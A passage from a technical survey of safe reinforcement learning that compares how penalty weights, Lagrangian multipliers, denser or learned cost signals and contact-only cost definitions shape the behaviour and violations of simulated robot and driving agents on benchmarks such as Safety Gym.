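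The result in Armament Burden isn't necessarily worse. If overloading does real harm, many people would accept a lower reward to get a cost of 3.7 instead of 49.8. The Lagrangian agent used its whole allowance because the limit permitted it.

CRAX shows the same variation with a fixed penalty weight of 1. On Level 1, the cost was 1.0 in Velocity and 150.8 in Push.

Searching for better weights becomes difficult when there are several rules. Roy and colleagues tried seven weights per rule, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward. The agent had to look at a marker 90% of the time, stay off lava 99% of the time and keep its energy from running out 99% of the time. With the marker rule alone, the agent satisfied the rule at all seven weights and also navigated well at many of them. With the marker and lava rules, it satisfied the rules and navigated well at only two of 49 combinations.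 With all three rules, it did so at none of 343.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues instead calculate a penalty large enough to keep an agent out of unsafe states. They consider tasks in which reaching an unsafe state ends the episode. In their simplest example, an agent loses 1 point per step and can reach the goal in two steps or an unsafe state in one. If the penalty for entering the unsafe state is only 1 point, the agent scores higher by entering it than by taking the longer route to the goal. Any penalty above 2 points makes the safe route better.

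Their general formula for the reward in an unsafe state, which they call the Minmax penalty, is:

min(R_min, (R_min − R_max) D / C)

R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest rewards, D is the longest expected time to the end of an episode, and C measures how much the choice of policy affects the chance of ending safely. Any reward below this value makes the best policy minimise the probability of an unsafe ending. Longer episodes and less controllable outcomes require a larger penalty.

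D and C are hard to measure, so in practice the agent uses the difference between the lowest and highest values it has estimated for any state as its penalty. In the harder Goal task, TRPO with this learned penalty hit hazards far less often than TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO did with a cost limit of 0, but its return was lower.

The calculation applies only when a violation ends the episode. In the original Goal task, where the robot can drive through a hazard and continue, the learned penalty still reduced violations during training, but the agent struggled to earn reward. The agent received the full penalty at every step inside a hazard, although the formula assumes a single penalty.

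## Learning from rare costs and from denser replacements

One difficulty of training under a strict cost limit is that the agent has fewer violations to learn from as it gets closer to meeting the limit. Several researchers have therefore replaced or supplemented the benchmark's cost signal so that more steps carry a cost.

### From a violation to a change in the policy

An episode's total cost doesn't show which of several hundred actions led to a violation. Most constrained algorithms therefore train a second neural network alongside the policy. This network, the cost critic, estimates how much discounted cost the agent will incur from its current state onwards. The cost advantage of an action, written A_c, is the extra future cost that follows from taking that action instead of acting as the policy usually does. A_r is the same quantity for reward. A Lagrangian method makes an action more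 likely if

A_r − λ A_c

is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose that λ is 0.5 and that driving straight ahead has a reward advantage of 0.3 and a cost advantage of 1.2. The result is −0.3, so the agent becomes less likely to drive straight ahead.

A violation affects the policy through the critic, which determines the actions to avoid, and through λ, which determines how much reward the agent gives up to avoid them. If a batch contains no violations, every step has a cost of zero, and the batch provides no new examples of dangerous actions. Raising λ can't make up for this, because λ multiplies a cost advantage of zero.

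The number of violations in the training data differs widely between the tasks in Bullet-Safety-Gym. Gronauer trained the ball on batches of 32,000 steps, or 128 full episodes of 250 steps. The table shows how many violations a batch contains when the agent exactly meets its limit, if each bomb or violating step has a cost of 1.

| | Ball Gather | Ball Circle |
|---|---|---|
| Cost limit per episode | 0.2 | 25 |
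| Total cost per batch | About 26 contacts | 3,200 violating steps |
| Share of steps with a cost | 0.08% | 10% |

The 128 episodes in Gather contain 26 contacts with bombs, so at least 102 episodes contain none. The critic can relate each contact to the steps before it, since with γ at 0.99 a contact 50 steps ahead still counts as about 0.6. But an agent that passes a centimetre from a bomb without touching it has the same future cost, zero, as one that never goes near it. To learn that close passes are risky, the critic has to compare many similar approaches, some of which ended in contact, and 26 contacts allow few such comparisons.

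The average cost is also less reliable in Gather than in Circle. If contacts are independent, a count of 26 typically varies by about 5, or 20%, from batch to batch. An agent exactly at the limit of 0.2 would often have a measured average of 0.16 or 0.24. The violating steps in Circle aren't independent, because the ball stays outside the zone for several steps at a time. But even if they came in 640 excursions of five steps each, the average would vary by only about 4%.

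Most of the algorithms in these benchmarks use each batch for one round of updates and then discard it. Ray and colleagues consider this a fundamental limit on safety during training, because such an agent has to keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them. They suggest methods that store past experience or learn a model of the environment.

### How small totals slow the multiplier

Rare costs also make λ rise slowly, because it grows in proportion to how far the average cost exceeds the limit. An unconstrained ball touches about 0.5 bombs per episode in Gather, 0.3 above the limit. In Circle, its cost exceeds the limit by about 55. With a learning rate of 0.1, the highest that Gronauer tried, λ would at first rise by 0.03 per update in Gather and by 5.5 in Circle. With his lowest rate, 0.001, λ would reach only 0.15 after all 500 updates in Gather, even if the agent's cost never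 fell.

A rare cost can also require a larger λ. Suppose steering around a bomb loses the agent 2 units of reward, and hitting it incurs a cost of 1. λ then has to exceed 2 before the detour is worthwhile, which takes nearly 70 updates at 0.03 each. If the same collision instead incurred a cost of 1 on each of 20 steps, and the designer raised the limit by the same factor, λ would only have to exceed 0.1, which would take one update.

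A designer can compensate with a higher learning rate, but this also amplifies the effect of random variation in the measured cost. CPO doesn't build up its multiplier over many updates, but it still depends on the critic, so it has the same difficulty identifying which actions lead to a bomb.

### Gather compared with the denser tasks

Gronauer's experiment shows whether these difficulties matter in practice. He trained five algorithms on all 16 tasks, with four random seeds for each setting. The algorithms were TRPO, TRPO-Lagrangian, CPO and two more constrained methods, primal-dual optimization (PDO) and Projection-based Constrained Policy Optimization (PCPO). PDO uses a learned multiplier to combine the reward and cost gradients in one update. PCPO first improves the reward and then moves the policy back towards the set of policies that meet the limit.

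For each constrained algorithm and task, Gronauer tried nine combinations of settings and reported the one with the best return within the limit, or the one with the smallest violation if none met it. The results therefore show each algorithm's performance after tuning. The table shows how many of the four agents met the limit in each task, with the average return in brackets as a percentage of TRPO's.

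| Task | TRPO-Lagrangian | CPO | PDO | PCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 4 (80%) | 4 (46%) | 3 (76%) | 4 (52%) |
| Gather | 2 (51%) | 4 (44%) | 4 (45%) | 4 (43%) |
| Reach | 4 (28%) | 3 (19%) | 4 (25%) | 3 (10%) |
| Run | 3 (32%) | 2 (32%) | 1 (28%) | 3 (30%) |

Gronauer noted that in Gather, TRPO-Lagrangian was weaker than the other three methods, which always brought the cost to the limit. A slow multiplier would produce this pattern, but one of the two failures was small. The car's cost was 35% above the limit, while the ball's was 9% above, which is less than the typical variation within a single batch.

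Across all four methods, agents met the limit in 14 of 16 cases in Gather but only 9 of 16 in Run, where an unconstrained agent violates the rule on more than 90% of steps. Some failures in Run were tiny, such as CPO's 2% overshoot with the car, but PDO finished at 3.6 to 5.7 times the limit with three of the four agents. Gronauer attributed this to agents learning to run so quickly that they exceed the limit after a few updates, which means the algorithm has to reduce cost sharply early on.

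How the two Lagrangian methods update λ may explain part of this pattern. TRPO-Lagrangian used the plain update, whereas PDO used Adam, which rescales each change by the recent size of the signal, so an excess of 0.3 and an excess of 55 move λ at similar speeds. This rescaling should help in Gather, where the excess is small, and hurt in Run, where it is very large. With Adam and a learning rate of 0.1, λ could reach only about 10 in the 100 updates of the ball's Run task, whereas the plain update would raise it by about 20 in a single step. The explanation is incomplete, because both methods failed with the drone in Run even with 500 updates.

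The comparison also can't isolate the effect of rare costs, because rewards are rare in Gather but not in Circle. With Ant, all four methods stayed below the cost limit in Gather but earned at most 14% of TRPO's return. These agents may have learned to avoid bombs, or they may have collected so little because they hardly moved. Rewarding the agent for approaching an apple as well, without changing the costs, would help to separate the two problems.

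### Violations at a limit of zero

An agent should have the fewest violations to learn from when the designer permits none. In *AutoCost*, He, Zhao and Liu (2023) trained CPO and PPO-Lagrangian on Safety Gym with a cost limit of zero. Both algorithms kept violating the constraint even after their results stopped improving. With a limit of 0.5, the average cost did fall to 0.5.

He and colleagues observed that the cost oscillates around the limit. With a positive limit, the swings can average out to an acceptable value, but with a limit of zero, the cost can only swing upwards. Their batches contained 30,000 steps, which is 30 episodes at Safety Gym's usual length. If a policy violated the constraint in one episode out of 100, about 74% of batches would contain no violations. Updates on those batches would give the agent new evidence about reward but not about what causes violations, so it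 could drift back towards riskier paths.

They first tried setting the limit below zero. Costs can't be negative, so no policy can meet such a limit, which pushes CPO into updates that only lower the cost. With a limit of −0.1, CPO came close to zero violations, and with −1 it reached zero, but its return dropped considerably.

Negative limits made little difference to PPO-Lagrangian. He et al. explain that the method still applies roughly the same penalty at each policy update. The limit affects which actions the update favours only through λ. PPO-Lagrangian did not become more cautious in their training runs, though one might expect it to eventually, since in the plain update a limit of −1 would keep raising λ even after violations stopped.

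Algorithms still often violate a cost limit of zero in more recent tests. In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) trained ten existing algorithms with this limit on seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks. They also tested a new method, SB-TRPO. Each of its updates aims for 75% of the largest cost reduction available and uses the remaining freedom to improve reward. The table gives results for the Point robot on the hardest Goal level and for a one-legged hopping robot with a speed limit.

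| Algorithm | Goal: episodes without a violation | Goal: return | Hopper: episodes without a violation | Hopper: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 47% | 2.8 | 58% | 890 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 79% | 0.11 | 60% | 160 |
| CPO | 86% | −1.5 | 100% | 880 |
| FOCOPS | 34% | 6.5 | 100% | 970 |
| SB-TRPO | 68% | 2.4 | 100% | 860 |

In some tasks, existing algorithms can reach zero violations and still earn a good return, as CPO and FOCOPS did with the hopper. On Goal, the safest agents earned almost nothing, and no method came close to 100%.

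Wagner and colleagues attribute the remaining violations partly to sparse cost signals and to noise in gradients estimated from limited data. They also note that the multiplier λ can never fall when the cost limit is zero, which makes Lagrangian methods very sensitive to λ's starting value.

Sparsity plausibly explains CPO's failure, since its batches of about 20 episodes would have contained roughly three with a violation. It is a less convincing explanation for PPO-Lagrangian, which finished with an average cost of 42 per episode on Goal. Each batch still contained about 840 violating steps, which was plenty to learn from, so the agent failed for some other reason. Wagner and colleagues changed only the algorithm, not the benchmark's costs, so their results don't test whether denser costs would help.

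### A cost for approaching hazards

After the negative limits, He and colleagues turned to the cost itself. They describe the usual costs as indicators, although their own environments used a penetration cost for hazards and a cost of 1 per step for touching a pillar. They replaced these costs with an approach cost. With h_t as the robot's distance from the nearest hazard at step t, the formula is:

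cost = max(h_(t−1) − h_t, 0)

If the robot moves 2 centimetres closer to the nearest hazard, the cost is 0.02. If it moves away or stays still, the cost is zero. Almost every useful movement through a cluttered scene brings the robot closer to some hazard, so this cost is above zero far more often than the original.

However, the approach cost contains little information about where the danger begins. Suppose a robot starts 1 metre from the centre of a single hazard of radius 0.2 metres and drives past it in a straight line. If distance is measured to the hazard's centre, the total cost is 1.00 for a path through the middle, 0.81 for a path 1 centimetre inside the edge and 0.79 for a path 1 centimetre outside it. Moving the path across the edge therefore lowers the total by 0.02, the same as any other 2-centimetre shift away from the centre. The total is also the same at any speed, because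 the robot covers the same distance towards the hazard.

He and colleagues also tried two variants. One drops the maximum, so that moving away has a negative cost. The other assigns a cost of 1 when the distance has not increased, so even a robot that stands still incurs a cost of 1 at every step. The agents trained on these costs, and the table shows how they performed under the original cost.

| Cost during training | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
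|---|---|---|
| max(h_(t−1) − h_t, 0) | Zero violations, poor return | Nearly zero violations, satisfactory return |
| h_(t−1) − h_t | Violations remained | Violations remained |
| 1 if h_(t−1) − h_t ≥ 0, otherwise 0 | Zero violations, very poor return | Nearly zero violations, very poor return |

The signed version failed because approach and retreat cancel out. Its sum over an episode equals the starting distance from the hazard minus the final distance. A robot can therefore drive through the middle of a hazard and finish with a total cost of zero, as long as it ends as far away as it started. He et al. conclude that the cost must not be negative.

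The approach cost worked much better for PPO-Lagrangian than for CPO, probably because an agent can hardly ever satisfy a limit of zero on this cost while moving around. CPO's updates then lower the cost rather than improve task performance, whereas PPO-Lagrangian always keeps some weight on reward. In the Goal task, the main reward is also based on a change in distance, measured from the goal. Apart from the bonus for arriving, a multiplier above 1 would make the penalty exceed the reward for any step straight towards both the goal and the nearest hazard, but the robot could still approach the goal from another side.

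### Searching for a cost function

None of their hand-written costs worked well for both algorithms, so He and colleagues searched for one automatically. They kept the original cost and added a second, non-negative cost computed by a neural network with only 41 parameters. The network took eight laser-style readings of nearby hazards as input.

The search began with 50 random networks. For each one, He and colleagues trained a CPO agent and a PPO-Lagrangian agent on the Goal task with the Point robot, limiting the sum of the two costs to zero. They scored each network by the agents' average violations under the original cost alone. They kept the best tenth of the networks and made the next 50 by adding random noise to the parameters of those networks or rescaling them. When more than a tenth of the networks led to zero violations, they selected among those by return.

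Every network in the first generation led to violations, but a growing number in later generations led to none. The whole search took 54 hours, compared with about 4 hours for ordinary training on the same task. Of the networks that led to no violations, He and colleagues chose the one with the highest return and tested it, unchanged, on tasks and robots not used in the search.

| Test | CPO with the added cost | PPO-Lagrangian with the added cost |
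|---|---|---|
| Other combinations of Goal or Push with hazards or pillars | Zero violations | Zero violations |
| Car robot | Zero violations | Zero violations |
| Doggo robot | No meaningful return | Zero violations |

With the original cost alone, neither algorithm reached zero cost on the Point robot's tasks. The added cost reduced the return. The network could make a competent agent safer, but CPO never learned to make Doggo walk well enough to do the task, with or without the added cost.

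A map of the chosen cost shows high values around a hazard, so the search had found a kind of proximity cost. The agents' actual violations fell to zero, but the sum of the two costs never reached its limit of zero. The constraint therefore kept pushing the agents to stay away from hazards.

He and colleagues compared the learned cost with hand-written costs that added a safety margin around each hazard. With a margin labelled "3x", both CPO and PPO-Lagrangian also reached zero violations, although their returns were much lower. Enlarging the penalised area by hand could therefore have achieved the same safety, and the main benefit of the search was a better return. They suggest that this may come from the selection step, which favours high returns among the safe candidates. The search also needed only the robot's sensor readings, whereas the hand-written margin required the exact distance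 to each hazard.

The learned cost did not fully replace the original. When He and colleagues trained agents on the learned cost alone, the agents committed far fewer violations than with the original cost alone, but still committed some. The search had only tested the two costs together.

### Costs written by a language model

A language model can also propose the cost function. In *E2CFD*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) gave one a description of the task, the safety requirement and the code for the original reward and cost. The model wrote several candidate functions, and the researchers could add imperfect ones of their own. A syntax check and a human reviewer removed faulty candidates. The system then trained an agent briefly with each remaining candidate, scored the results with a function the language model had also written, and combined the candidates into a weighted sum. The language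 model used this sum as the starting point for the next round.

Wang and colleagues add the resulting cost to the reward as a penalty and train with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. Although the signal is called a cost, the method is unconstrained and has no threshold or multiplier. They instead use the scoring function to find the right strength for the penalty.

The experiment used one task, where the episode ends once the Point robot reaches a goal. Training lasted a million steps, with three random seeds. The table compares ordinary PPO with agents trained on costs written by a language model. "Early" and "late" refer to how long each candidate trained before the system scored it.

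| Cost and scoring | Goals reached | Hazard exposures per episode | Training time relative to PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no penalty | 100% | 0.220 | 1.0 |
| First scoring function, late | 100% | 0.000 | 1.6 |
| First scoring function, early | 100% | 0.023 | 1.1 |
| Second scoring function, late | 87% | 0.013 | 1.8 |
| Second scoring function, early | 100% | 0.039 | 1.1 |

These are large reductions, and the system's final cost also outperformed the best hand-written costs that Wang and colleagues tried. But they kept the hazards in the same places in every episode, to make the cost functions easier to interpret and to avoid layouts with no safe route. An agent can then learn one set of safe routes, whereas Safety Gym shuffles its layouts so that agents have to learn to recognise and avoid hazards in general. Even unconstrained PPO had only about one exposure every five episodes. The results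 don't show how the same costs would perform in a shuffled scene.

The comparison with constrained algorithms is also uneven. In one test, Wang and colleagues gave methods such as CPO and PPO-Lagrangian a cost limit of 10, while their own agent, which finished with a lower cost, had no such allowance. In a fairer test, with a limit of zero, their agent again came closest to zero violations on average. CPO had a better distribution of costs across episodes but performed very poorly on the task.

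*Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) uses a language model for the simpler purpose of writing a function that returns 0 for safe observations and 1 for unsafe ones. The prompt instructs the model to be somewhat conservative and allows it to count situations close to a violation as unsafe. The result is still an indicator cost, but it covers a larger region, so more steps in the data carry a cost.

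### Remembering past violations

An extra cost can also be temporary. In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) first compared the cost critic's estimates with actual costs averaged over 1,000 episodes. The estimates were consistently too low, both in CPO and in the Lagrangian method with the damped multiplier update.

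The error arises because the agent prefers actions with low estimated costs, and some of those estimates are low only by mistake. Suppose two actions each have a true future cost of 10, and the critic's estimate for each is 8 or 12 with equal probability, independently of the other. Each estimate is right on average, but the lower of the two is 8 in three cases out of four, so its average is 9. An agent that keeps choosing the action with the lower estimate will therefore underestimate future cost by 1 on average.

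Gao and colleagues store the states in which the agent recently incurred a cost and add an extra cost when it enters similar ones. The extra cost depends on the ten most similar stored states. If l is the distance between the current state and a stored one, after a random projection that shortens the description, their similarity is:

0.001 / (l² + 0.001)

This is 1 for identical states, 0.5 at a distance of about 0.03 and 0.09 at a distance of 0.1, so the extra cost is concentrated very close to past violations. The weight on this extra cost rises when the critic underestimates and falls when it overestimates. The weight also shrinks during training, so the critic eventually returns to estimating the benchmark's own cost.

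With this addition, agents had substantially fewer violations during training on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with returns similar to or better than those of the other methods. Gao and colleagues then replaced the extra cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15. Returns fell, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3. A constant raises the estimate equally everywhere, so it provides no information about which places to avoid. The benefit of the stored states must therefore come largely from where they add the cost. The method still needs some violations first, because an empty memory adds no cost.

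### Spreading one violation over earlier steps

The costs described so far change an episode's total cost, and therefore the rule the agent has to follow. In *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL*, Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2026) keep the total the same and change only when the cost occurs. Their agent learns offline, from a fixed set of recorded episodes, and collects no experience of its own. A monitor stops each recording at the first unsafe step, which gets a cost of 1, and all other steps get a cost of 0.

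Gelo and colleagues train a network to predict, from the part of an episode seen so far, whether it will end in a violation. The new cost of a step is the change in this prediction. If the predictions after the first four steps of an unsafe episode are 0.02, 0.05, 0.30 and 0.80, those steps have costs of 0.02, 0.03, 0.25 and 0.50. The last step receives whatever brings the total to exactly 1, here 0.20, however poor the predictions are.

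Because each episode's total cost is unchanged, without discounting each policy has the same expected cost as before, and the best policy under a given limit is also the same. With discounting, a cost moved to an earlier step counts for more, so the two problems are no longer exactly equivalent. The new costs can be negative when the danger recedes. Negative values ruined the signed distance cost of He and colleagues, but they are harmless here because the total still shows whether a violation occurred.

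Gelo and colleagues recorded 5,000 episodes for each of two tasks, a simulated highway and a robot arm that has to reach a target without entering a spherical hazard. They trained the same offline Lagrangian method on three kinds of cost: the original cost at the final step, the redistributed cost, and a cost from a classifier that scored each step by how likely it was to belong to an unsafe episode or to be the step where the monitor stopped one.

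Redistribution reduced violation rates roughly fivefold across the two tasks. On the highway, agents trained on the redistributed cost did not differ significantly in return from an agent that ignored safety (p = 0.35), though a test on a few training runs could easily miss a moderate loss. The researchers also mapped the critics' estimates. With the original cost, these were near zero almost everywhere except at the point of violation, even dangerously close to other cars. With the redistributed cost, they rose gradually as the car approached traffic. The classifier's estimates were high only in a small area around the violation, and agents trained with it had more violations than those trained on the redistributed cost. Making a cost denser is therefore not enough if the added values are in the wrong places.

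Label errors also increased violations less with the redistributed cost than with the other two costs. Gelo and colleagues found this both when they moved the stopping point by up to 15 steps and when they reversed the safety labels of 20% of episodes. They caution that the network learns which situations tend to precede a violation, not which actions cause one.

### Denser costs and wider margins

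Gelo and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest evidence that cost sparsity itself makes learning harder, since their new cost describes almost the same problem as the old one. The evidence from He and colleagues is harder to interpret because their added cost was both denser and stricter. An agent that has to stay well away from hazards will commit fewer violations even if learning is no easier, and a stricter rule would also explain the lower returns. Prompting a language model to treat near-violations as unsafe creates the same ambiguity.

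Offline data also differ from the original problem in that the number of violations in a fixed dataset stays the same throughout training. An agent that learns by acting commits fewer as it improves, which is when the critic most needs examples. Gao and colleagues come closest to testing this situation, but their method also corrects the critic's estimates directly, so the improvement can't be attributed to the extra cost alone.

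Existing benchmark results don't settle the matter either. CRAX contains both indicator costs and costs that grow with the size of a violation, but Tomilin and colleagues assign them to different tasks, which also differ in robots and rewards. A more direct test would be to train the same algorithm on a task such as Gather, once with the original cost and once with a redistributed one, and let the agent collect its own data. Both versions would permit the same number of bombs, so a difference in violations would reflect how easily the agent learned from each cost.

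## What contact-only costs leave unpenalised

A contact-only cost stays at zero until the agent touches an object or enters a marked area. An agent could learn such a cost perfectly and still behave in ways most people would call dangerous. The cost definitions determine which behaviours go unpenalised, but the evidence that agents engage in them is uneven.

### Near misses

Under a contact-only cost, a robot can pass a millimetre from a pillar at full speed, as often as it likes, at no cost.

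*Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (Hao, 2026) tested whether agents learn to do this. A simulated robot arm had to reach a goal with two upright pillars, each 3 centimetres in radius, in the way. The tip of the arm could pass through the pillars, but each step inside one reduced the reward by 0.2. Every step also reduced it by 0.05, to discourage detours. The policy's observations didn't include the pillars, but they stood in nearly the same places in every episode, so the policy could learn where they were.

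Hao compared this reward with one that added a proximity penalty, which began 8 centimetres from a pillar's surface and grew as the arm got closer. Hao then made the pillars thicker without retraining the policies. The table shows how closely the arm passed the original pillars and how often it reached the goal without a collision.

| Penalty | Smallest gap | Success, 3 cm radius | Success, 4 cm | Success, 5.5 cm |
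|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact, 0.2 | 9.6 mm | 92.5% | 32.9% | 9.5% |
| Contact, 5 | 9.9 mm | 94.8% | 24.4% | 8.8% |
| Contact, 10 | 17.3 mm | 90.2% | 55.6% | 18.0% |
| Contact, 0.2, plus proximity | 47.9 mm | 94.3% | 94.3% | 89.4% |

With the original contact penalty alone, the arm learned to pass within a centimetre of the pillars. Increasing that penalty 25-fold changed almost nothing. A 50-fold increase widened the average gap, but only 2 of 10 training runs still succeeded at least half the time with the thickest pillars, compared with all 30 runs that used the proximity penalty. The runs with the proximity penalty took paths about 19% longer and reached the goal slightly less often at the end of training.

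At the original pillar size, success rates with and without the proximity penalty did not differ significantly. Counting only collisions at that size would not have revealed the difference in how closely the arm passed.

Hao used fixed penalties in the reward and tested no constrained algorithm. A Lagrangian method's penalty would also apply only to contact, so it would probably leave similarly narrow gaps. Unlike Hao's arm, the benchmark robots can sense hazards, but the proximity penalty also helped when Hao let the policy observe the pillars.

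But agents don't necessarily learn everything a rule permits. Hao's arm could also have avoided the pillars by passing over them, and two of the rewards tested did not penalise this. None of the trained policies did so, probably because the lower route earned more reward.

Near misses happen more often than collisions, which also makes them useful for measuring safety. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a proximity cost in a highway-merging task because collisions are too rare in short simulations to reveal changes in safety.

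### Two sample episodes from CRAX

A robot's path can show behaviour that its total cost does not. Tomilin and colleagues plot two episodes of the Level 1 Goal task, which has 12 round hazards that the robot can drive through. PPO drives through hazards and reaches 33 goals, while CRPO goes round most of the hazards and reaches 31.

On Level 3 of Circle, PPO spends the entire episode outside the boundary that CRPO stays within.

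Each Goal path covers a single episode, so the paths show that a trained agent can avoid most hazards and still reach nearly as many goals, but not how often it does so. They also don't show that avoiding hazards typically means reaching two fewer goals. Each new goal appears at a random place, so luck alone could account for that difference.

The plots also use red only for steps that have a cost. A reader can see roughly how close the rest of the path comes to a hazard, but Tomilin and colleagues don't report the distances. Averaging each episode's smallest distance to a hazard over the 128 test episodes would show whether CRPO keeps a margin or passes close to the edges, as Hao's arm did.

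### Impact speed

With an indicator cost, a robot touching a pillar incurs a cost of 1 per step, whether it creeps into the pillar or hits it at full speed. The faster collision can incur a lower total cost, because a robot that bounces off soon loses contact, while one that leans gently against the pillar incurs a cost at every step. Vases are a partial exception, because a harder knock usually makes a vase slide for longer, which adds to the cost.

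Ray and colleagues' Safety Gym metrics don't include impact speeds, so they can't show whether agents trained on these costs hit things harder than necessary.

Evidence from a different kind of task suggests that agents use excessive force when nothing discourages it. *ContactRL* (2025) concerns robots that work in physical contact with people. When the reward covered only reaching the target, contact forces exceeded the safety limit of 50 newtons in 52% of test runs. Adding a force term reduced this to 13% without slowing the robot. Also adding terms for jerky movement and proximity reduced it to 0.2%, with a median peak force below 10 newtons.

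Contact was part of the task here, so the experiment doesn't show how hard an agent would hit something it was supposed to avoid.

Impact speed matters most when a collision is unavoidable. Wang, Sidorenko and Thunberg (2025), in *How to Brake?*, consider three vehicles in a line. The first brakes suddenly, and the agent controls how the middle one brakes. They cite studies that link the difference in speed at impact to the severity of the driver's injuries. If vehicles A and B collide with a speed difference v, their formula for the harm to A is:

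harm to A = v² m_B / (m_A + m_B)

Here m_A and m_B are the vehicles' masses. For two equally heavy vehicles, the combined harm is v². Suppose the middle vehicle can have either one collision at 10 metres per second or two at 3 metres per second. The total harm is 100 for the first option and 18 for the second, but a cost of 1 per collision would favour the first.

### Severity

Even at the same speed, some contacts do more harm than others, but an indicator cost treats them all alike. *Collision-Aware Humanoid Whole-Body Control under Imperfect Tracking Targets* (2026) gives the example of a humanoid robot that briefly brushes something with its arm and one that presses its torso against an obstacle.

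In that work's hardest tests, a controller called Blind had relatively severe torso collisions. The proposed method, RECAL, almost eliminated these, and its remaining contacts mostly involved the arms. Another controller, PointNet, had similar arm forces to RECAL but completed far fewer runs without a collision. Collision counts and force measurements therefore can't substitute for each other. Some controllers followed their commanded movements closely only because they kept pushing through obstacles, which increased the force.

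A cost can include severity. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) trains a car to steer out of danger, using a cost that is zero inside a learned set of safe states and rises continuously to a maximum of 1 as the car leaves this set. The stated purpose is to let the cost critic distinguish slight violations from severe ones, which a binary cost would prevent. However, all violations severe enough to reach the maximum receive the same cost.

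### A second violation during a first

Safety Gym caps the aggregate cost, so a second violation adds nothing while the first is still being penalised. A robot can hit vases while it is inside a hazard, or enter a hazard while a vase is still sliding, without any additional penalty.

No published Safety Gym result appears to show agents doing this, so it remains an inference from the code. The opportunity is also limited, because an agent that meets the usual cost limit of 25 is in violation on at most 2.5% of steps on average, and only on those steps can it commit a second violation without adding to its cost. An agent trained without a constraint has more such steps, but cost doesn't affect its training.

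Researchers could check this without changing the simulator, because Safety Gym also reports each kind of cost separately. They could train one agent on the aggregate indicator and another on the sum of the separate costs, then compare how often each hits a vase while inside a hazard. In CRAX's Goal and Push tasks, the cost is a sum over all hazards, so a second hazard adds to it.

### Objects and people without a cost

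The cost signal does not discourage an agent from damaging objects it leaves out, such as the single vase in Goal level 1 or the single pillar in Push level 1. Similarly, in CRAX's Push task, the robot incurs a cost for entering a hazard, but pushing the block through one adds no cost. If the hazards represented wet paint, the robot could push the block through all of them and keep its cost at zero.

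Ray et al. and Tomilin et al. report costs and rewards, from which we can't tell how often agents do the things that contact-only costs leave unpenalised. In the Safety Gym tasks, bumping into the object may slow the robot down, so the reward could discourage some contact even without a cost.

The choice of whom to protect matters more on a road. In *Learning to Drive Ethically*, Li and Okhrin (2025) train a simulated car with a Lagrangian method. They multiply the probability of a collision by its estimated harm and use the resulting risks in the cost. Harm depends on how much each road user's speed would change, and the lighter one's changes more. If a car weighing 1,500 kilograms hits a stationary pedestrian weighing 75 kilograms at 10 metres per second, the formula gives a change of about 9.5 metres per second for the pedestrian and 0.5 for the car.

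Li and Okhrin define two versions of the cost. The "ethical" version combines the average risk to everyone, the differences in risk between road users and the worst possible harm. The "selfish" version includes only the risk to the car itself, so hitting a pedestrian adds very little to it. The reward separately deducts 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, so a car trained with the selfish cost is still penalised for doing so.

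### The longest run of violating steps

An indicator cost still gives some information about severity, because the length of a violation shows how long the agent stayed in danger. In *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) propose a metric called expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC). For each training episode, they find the longest unbroken run of steps with a cost and divide it by the episode's length. They take the highest value in each batch of episodes and then average the worst tenth of the batches, separately for each third of training.

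Suppose two 1,000-step episodes each have a total cost of 25. The value is 0.025 if the violations form one unbroken run and 0.001 if they are all isolated.

Eckel and colleagues trained five algorithms on three Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a cost limit of 25 and three random seeds. Three are based on Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), which reuses stored experience. SAC-Lagrangian adds the usual multiplier, WCSAC limits the average of the worst outcomes instead of the overall average, and SAC-LB uses a penalty that rises steeply near the cost limit. The table shows selected results from two tasks. The last column is the EMCC for the final third of training.

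| Task | Algorithm | Return | Final cost | Cost rate | Longest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | SAC-Lagrangian | 57.5 | 182.4 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Circle | WCSAC | 1.3 | 92.7 | 0.18 | 0.64 |
| Circle | TRPO-Lagrangian | 19.8 | 74.7 | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| Goal | SAC-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 57.1 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Goal | CPO | −0.4 | 42.6 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| Goal | TRPO-Lagrangian | −1.6 | 27.1 | 0.05 | 0.39 |

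In both tasks, SAC-Lagrangian had the highest final cost of the algorithms shown but the shortest runs of consecutive violating steps. On Goal, CPO's value of 0.19 corresponds to a run of about 190 steps in a 1,000-step episode. Crossing a hazard takes far fewer steps, and CPO earned almost no return, so its robot was probably sitting inside a hazard. SAC-Lagrangian reached many goals and most likely crossed hazards more often but more briefly.

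Some of these comparisons are unfair to TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO. Their batches contained 10 episodes on Goal and 20 on Circle, while the SAC methods' batches contained only one. The highest value among 10 or 20 episodes tends to exceed the value from a single episode, even if the agents behave identically. If episodes were independent, the metric would reflect roughly the worst 1% of episodes for CPO on Goal but the worst 10% for SAC-Lagrangian.

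This difference doesn't fully explain why the metrics disagree. SAC-Lagrangian and WCSAC both used single-episode batches on Circle. WCSAC had about half the cost rate and half the final cost of SAC-Lagrangian, but its longest runs were three times as long.

Whether one long violation is worse than several short ones with the same total cost depends on what the cost represents. A long exposure to heat may be much worse than several short ones, but in collisions each new contact may do fresh damage. A robot that hits 100 vases for one step each would still have a lower EMCC than one that leans against a pillar for ten steps. The metric also depends only on whether a step has a cost, so it doesn't reflect near misses, impact speed or a second violation during a first.

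### Agents that end episodes early

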